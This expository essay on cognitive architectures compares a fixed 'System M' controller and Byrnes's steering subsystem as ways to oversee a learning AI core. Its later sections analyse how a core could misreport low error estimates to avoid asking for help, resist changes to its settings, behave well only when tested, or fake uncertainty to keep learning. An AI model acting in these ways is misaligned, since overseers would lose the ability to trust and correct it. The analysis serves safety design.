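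which gives the probability of each control action aᵐ when the system's internal state is sᵐ. That state is a short list of numbers. Some describe how the core is doing, such as prediction error, uncertainty and novelty. Others come from the body, such as energy level and pain, or from built-in detectors for things like a direct gaze or an object rushing towards the agent. The control actions open and close data paths, turn learning on or off in each system, and start replay from memory. Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the part of a computer network that decides where data should go but doesn't process the data itself.

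Several modes then differ mainly in how the controller connects the parts.

| Mode | Source of input | Where actions go | What can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The senses | Mostly into directing attention | System A |
| Trial and error | The senses | The outside world | System B |
| Imagination | Memory | An internal simulation | Both, from imagined successes |
| Sleep | Memory | Nowhere, because the path is closed | Both |

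This describes consolidation better than a raised learning rate does, and it agrees with the two-store theory of the brain and with the sleep phases that engineers have built. It describes proof and idea search less well. System M can choose between habit and planning, and between exploring and exploiting, but the table has no obvious place for the difference between proposing a step and checking it.

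### A controller that evolves but never learns

Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M should stay fixed for the agent's whole life, as a hardwired table that determines when to explore, plan and act. They admit that this "may seem a bit extreme", since people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed rule can allow new strategies. If the controller always responds to pointing, eye contact and a commanding tone by feeding the learning systems whatever the teacher is showing, a pupil can acquire methods that evolution did not supply.

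The fixed table still has to come from somewhere, and they suggest a loop that imitates evolution. An agent starts from a set of numbers φ, which plays the role of its genes:

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

During its life, experience changes A and B while M stays the same. At the end, a fitness function scores the whole life, and an outer loop adjusts φ to improve the next generation's score. People would design only the fitness function and the environments.

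The outer loop gets only one data point from each entire life. If evolving a good controller takes a million lives, and each life learns from a million examples, the total is a trillion examples. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied such nested problems in simple settings. They suggest starting with easy environments and gradually making them more varied.

The design is a blueprint that has not yet been built, but parts of it exist. One well-known method replays past events more often when the learner's prediction was badly wrong, and an existing controller decides how long an agent should simulate before it acts. No experiment shows that a single fixed controller could manage all of these jobs together.

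It isn't clear what the table should contain either. Their list of signals from animals links low stress to simulation and exploration, and high stress to quick reactions and exploitation. Adaptive gain theory instead links a sustained high level of noradrenaline to exploration. Stress and noradrenaline are different, but they often rise together, so an engineer copying the brain would have to know which account was right before putting either in the table.

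### A brain in two parts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also separates a learning core from a mostly fixed controller, but bases the division on brain anatomy. His "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. He argues that its outputs are useless at birth and that it learns everything within a lifetime. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals, and can trigger some actions by itself.

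For example, a mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape may be a bird of prey. Its genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because they can't specify in advance which neurons there, if any, will learn to recognise such shapes. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own simple vision, which the brainstem provides. For this reason, Byrnes considers having two visual systems good design, not an evolutionary accident.

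Byrnes suggests that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, as Doya had proposed. He notes that blocking some of its receptors severely impairs the ability to form new memories, and that stimulating acetylcholine fibres to the amygdala speeds up learning. In one drug study, people could still recall old memories and hold things in mind briefly, but did worse on tasks that required storing something new. Dopamine is a poorer candidate because its signal can go above or below a baseline, while a learning rate should never be negative.

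The sleep experiments fit better with the idea that acetylcholine sets the learning rate for new input and a different process handles replay than with the idea that it multiplies all learning. If it multiplied all learning, its low level in slow-wave sleep should hinder consolidation, but the low level seems to help. Byrnes also thinks that acetylcholine can rise in just the part of the visual cortex that processes what a person is attending to, so this learning rate would not be one global number.

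His steering subsystem does two jobs that this hypothesis needs to distinguish. It adjusts how fast the core learns, a control variable that acetylcholine affects. It also supplies rewards, such as those for food or the company of friends, which affect what the core learns to pursue. A controller could have excellent settings for proof, idea search and consolidation and still train the core to pursue something harmful.

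### What an artificial system could leave out

An engineer doesn't have to copy every steering signal. Hunger, thirst and the fear of spiders serve a body and an environment that a mathematical reasoner doesn't have, so it could do without them. Some signals have simple replacements. The remaining computing budget could replace fatigue, and a stop command could interrupt every plan at once, as pain does in animals.

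Byrnes thinks general intelligence may require other signals, at least early in training. His main example is curiosity. A system that knows nothing has no reason to look for information unless something rewards it for doing so. Once it is knowledgeable, it can seek information as a means to its other goals, so its designers could probably switch off the built-in drive. Curiosity may also need direction, such as a drive to attend to people and language. Without that direction, Byrnes suggests, a system might spend forever finding deeper patterns in Rule 110, the simple row-rewriting procedure that Lee and colleagues used as a test.

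Social instincts are the hardest case. Byrnes argues that general intelligence doesn't require them, because some people with very little sympathy or guilt understand the world and carry out elaborate plans. But he thinks the desire to act ethically rests on these instincts, and nobody knows how the brain produces them. He therefore expects developers to build the drives that make a system capable, leave out sympathy because it is difficult, and add new drives that suit their business. A drive to increase a bank balance, for example, would work well at first but fail badly once the system could borrow money or break into the bank's website.

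Much of this reasoning assumes a system that learns from scratch. A language model learns a lot from human text, including representations of sympathy and guilt, before it receives any reward. A designer who uses such a model as the core therefore has more to build on than Byrnes allows for, although having these representations doesn't show that the model will act on them.

### The case for a small, fixed controller

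The safety argument for a separate controller begins with how hard the core is to check. A large network has billions of weights that nobody can read. Learning keeps changing them, so a test result may be out of date after the next night of consolidation.

A small controller is much easier to check. If it reads five signals and distinguishes four levels of each, it has 1,024 possible inputs, and a tester can look up its output for each one. If the controller never learns, this check stays valid however much the core changes. A program can also confirm each day that the controller's file is unchanged.

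Such a controller could enforce rules about modes. For example, it could block weight changes while the system is reading web pages, so that a hidden instruction is less likely to become permanent. It could also allow learning only when the system can't take outside actions, and keep the new weights out of use until they pass a fixed set of tests. The core doesn't need to understand or agree with these rules. Ordinary software can detect whether the system is connected to the web, so the controller doesn't need to get that information from the core.

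Dupoux and colleagues worry that an agent with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals, and similarly suggest that people should be able to audit System M, intervene in it and constrain it. A separate controller gives people a definite place to do this, whereas Switch-Reasoner's decisions about when to think are spread through its weights.

The controllers that have worked best so far don't fit this argument, because they are too large to inspect line by line. The one that made base models reason well contained an entire thinking model, and NeuMoSync's controller produced four numbers for every neuron. Evolution might not produce a readable System M either, unless the fitness function penalised complexity or people limited System M's size from the start.

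A fixed controller also preserves any mistakes in its design. LeCun's 2022 design has the same problem with its "intrinsic cost", a hardwired measure of the agent's discomfort. Hardwiring protects the measure from the core, but if the designers left something out, the agent will never learn to take it into account. It is probably best if authorised people can change the controller but the core can't, and if they run a full set of tests after each change.

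### Would a cortex alone be safe?

The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does but draws a more reassuring conclusion. He thinks the cortex learns a model of the world and, like a map, has no goals of its own, while greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain. He therefore expects machines that copy only the cortex to pose little danger.

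Byrnes replies that nobody plans to use a cortex on its own. People want AI systems that do things, so developers will connect the learning part to some source of goals, and safety depends on what that source contains. He also thinks a learning subsystem without steering signals would be of little use, because nothing would direct it towards what matters. Surgically disconnected cortex gives this some support, since it produces slow waves while the patient is awake, but it has lost its sensory input as well as its steering signals.

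A base language model is probably the closest thing anyone has built to a cortex alone, and it fits neither view neatly. It is useful, and it learns by prediction, without rewards. But its training text is full of people pursuing goals, so it can write the next step of a fraud as readily as the next step of a recipe. A core can therefore pick up patterns of goal-directed behaviour from its data even if its controller never supplied a goal, and inspecting the controller would not reveal those patterns.

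### Signals that stop meaning what they should

A controller acts on signals that stand in for what its designers care about. Dupoux and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured reproduction but gave animals drives such as play and exploration. These drives usually help, but they can lead to addiction or self-harm when they no longer suit the environment. Artificial agents could have the same weakness. An agent rewarded for surprise might keep watching a screen of random static, which it can never learn to predict. Rewarding progress in prediction would avoid this problem, since the agent can't get better at predicting static, but it might then prefer easy puzzles to useful work.

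Simple detectors are easy to inspect but easy to fool. According to Dupoux and colleagues, babies' preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. This works in a nursery because most such shapes there are faces. A controller that trusted any message with the right format or tone would be just as simple, and anyone who learned the format could use it to open the learning path.

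The core itself may be a bigger source of trouble, because Systems A and B produce the prediction error, confidence and novelty signals that the controller uses to monitor them. Dupoux and colleagues recognise that System M depends on these signals being well calibrated, which is partly why they want to develop all three systems together.

Suppose the controller asks a person for help whenever the core estimates its chance of error at more than 5 per cent. Training rewards finished tasks, and each request for help causes a delay. Any change to the weights that lowers the estimate will tend to increase reward, whether or not the core makes fewer errors. After enough training, the core could be wrong 20 per cent of the time, estimate its chance of error at 2 per cent, and never trigger a request. This could happen without any part of the system intending it, and while the controller follows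 its table correctly. A similar effect, entropy collapse, already occurs in models trained on maths.

Designers can reduce the problem by measuring as much as they can outside the core. Software can record energy use, running time and failed tests without using the core's own estimates. Confidence is harder to measure, but testers can mix in questions with known answers and compare the reported error rate with the real one. This works less well for a research plan or a new idea, where an accurate signal of uncertainty would be most useful.

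### An agent that objects to new settings

A core capable enough to understand its controller might also try to influence it. People do this to their own steering systems when they drink coffee to stay alert or use contraception to get the reward of sex without the reproduction that evolution favoured. Byrnes points out that the steering subsystem does not directly represent concepts such as debt or popularity, so the part of the brain that issues rewards has far less information about the world than the part that receives them.

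An agent with a goal also has a reason to keep the settings that help it reach that goal. If it expects to succeed 90 per cent of the time with its current settings and 40 per cent after a planned change, preventing the change raises its expected chance of success by 50 percentage points. The agent only has to predict what the change will do to have this reason, even if it has no fear of being altered. Byrnes's imagined agent with a drive to increase a bank balance would resist losing that drive for this reason.

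The argument is strongest for changes to rewards. A switch from idea search to proof doesn't change the agent's goals and may help it reach them, so the agent has much less reason to object. Turning off learning or blocking outside actions falls between these two cases, because the agent might lose opportunities it expected to use.

Keeping the controller on a separate machine, where the core has no write permission, would stop the most direct kind of interference. It would not stop an agent from persuading the people who do have permission, or from behaving well whenever it recognised a test. The agent could also influence the controller through the core's estimates. If it wanted to keep learning, it could report high uncertainty so that the controller would leave learning on, without changing any entry in the table.
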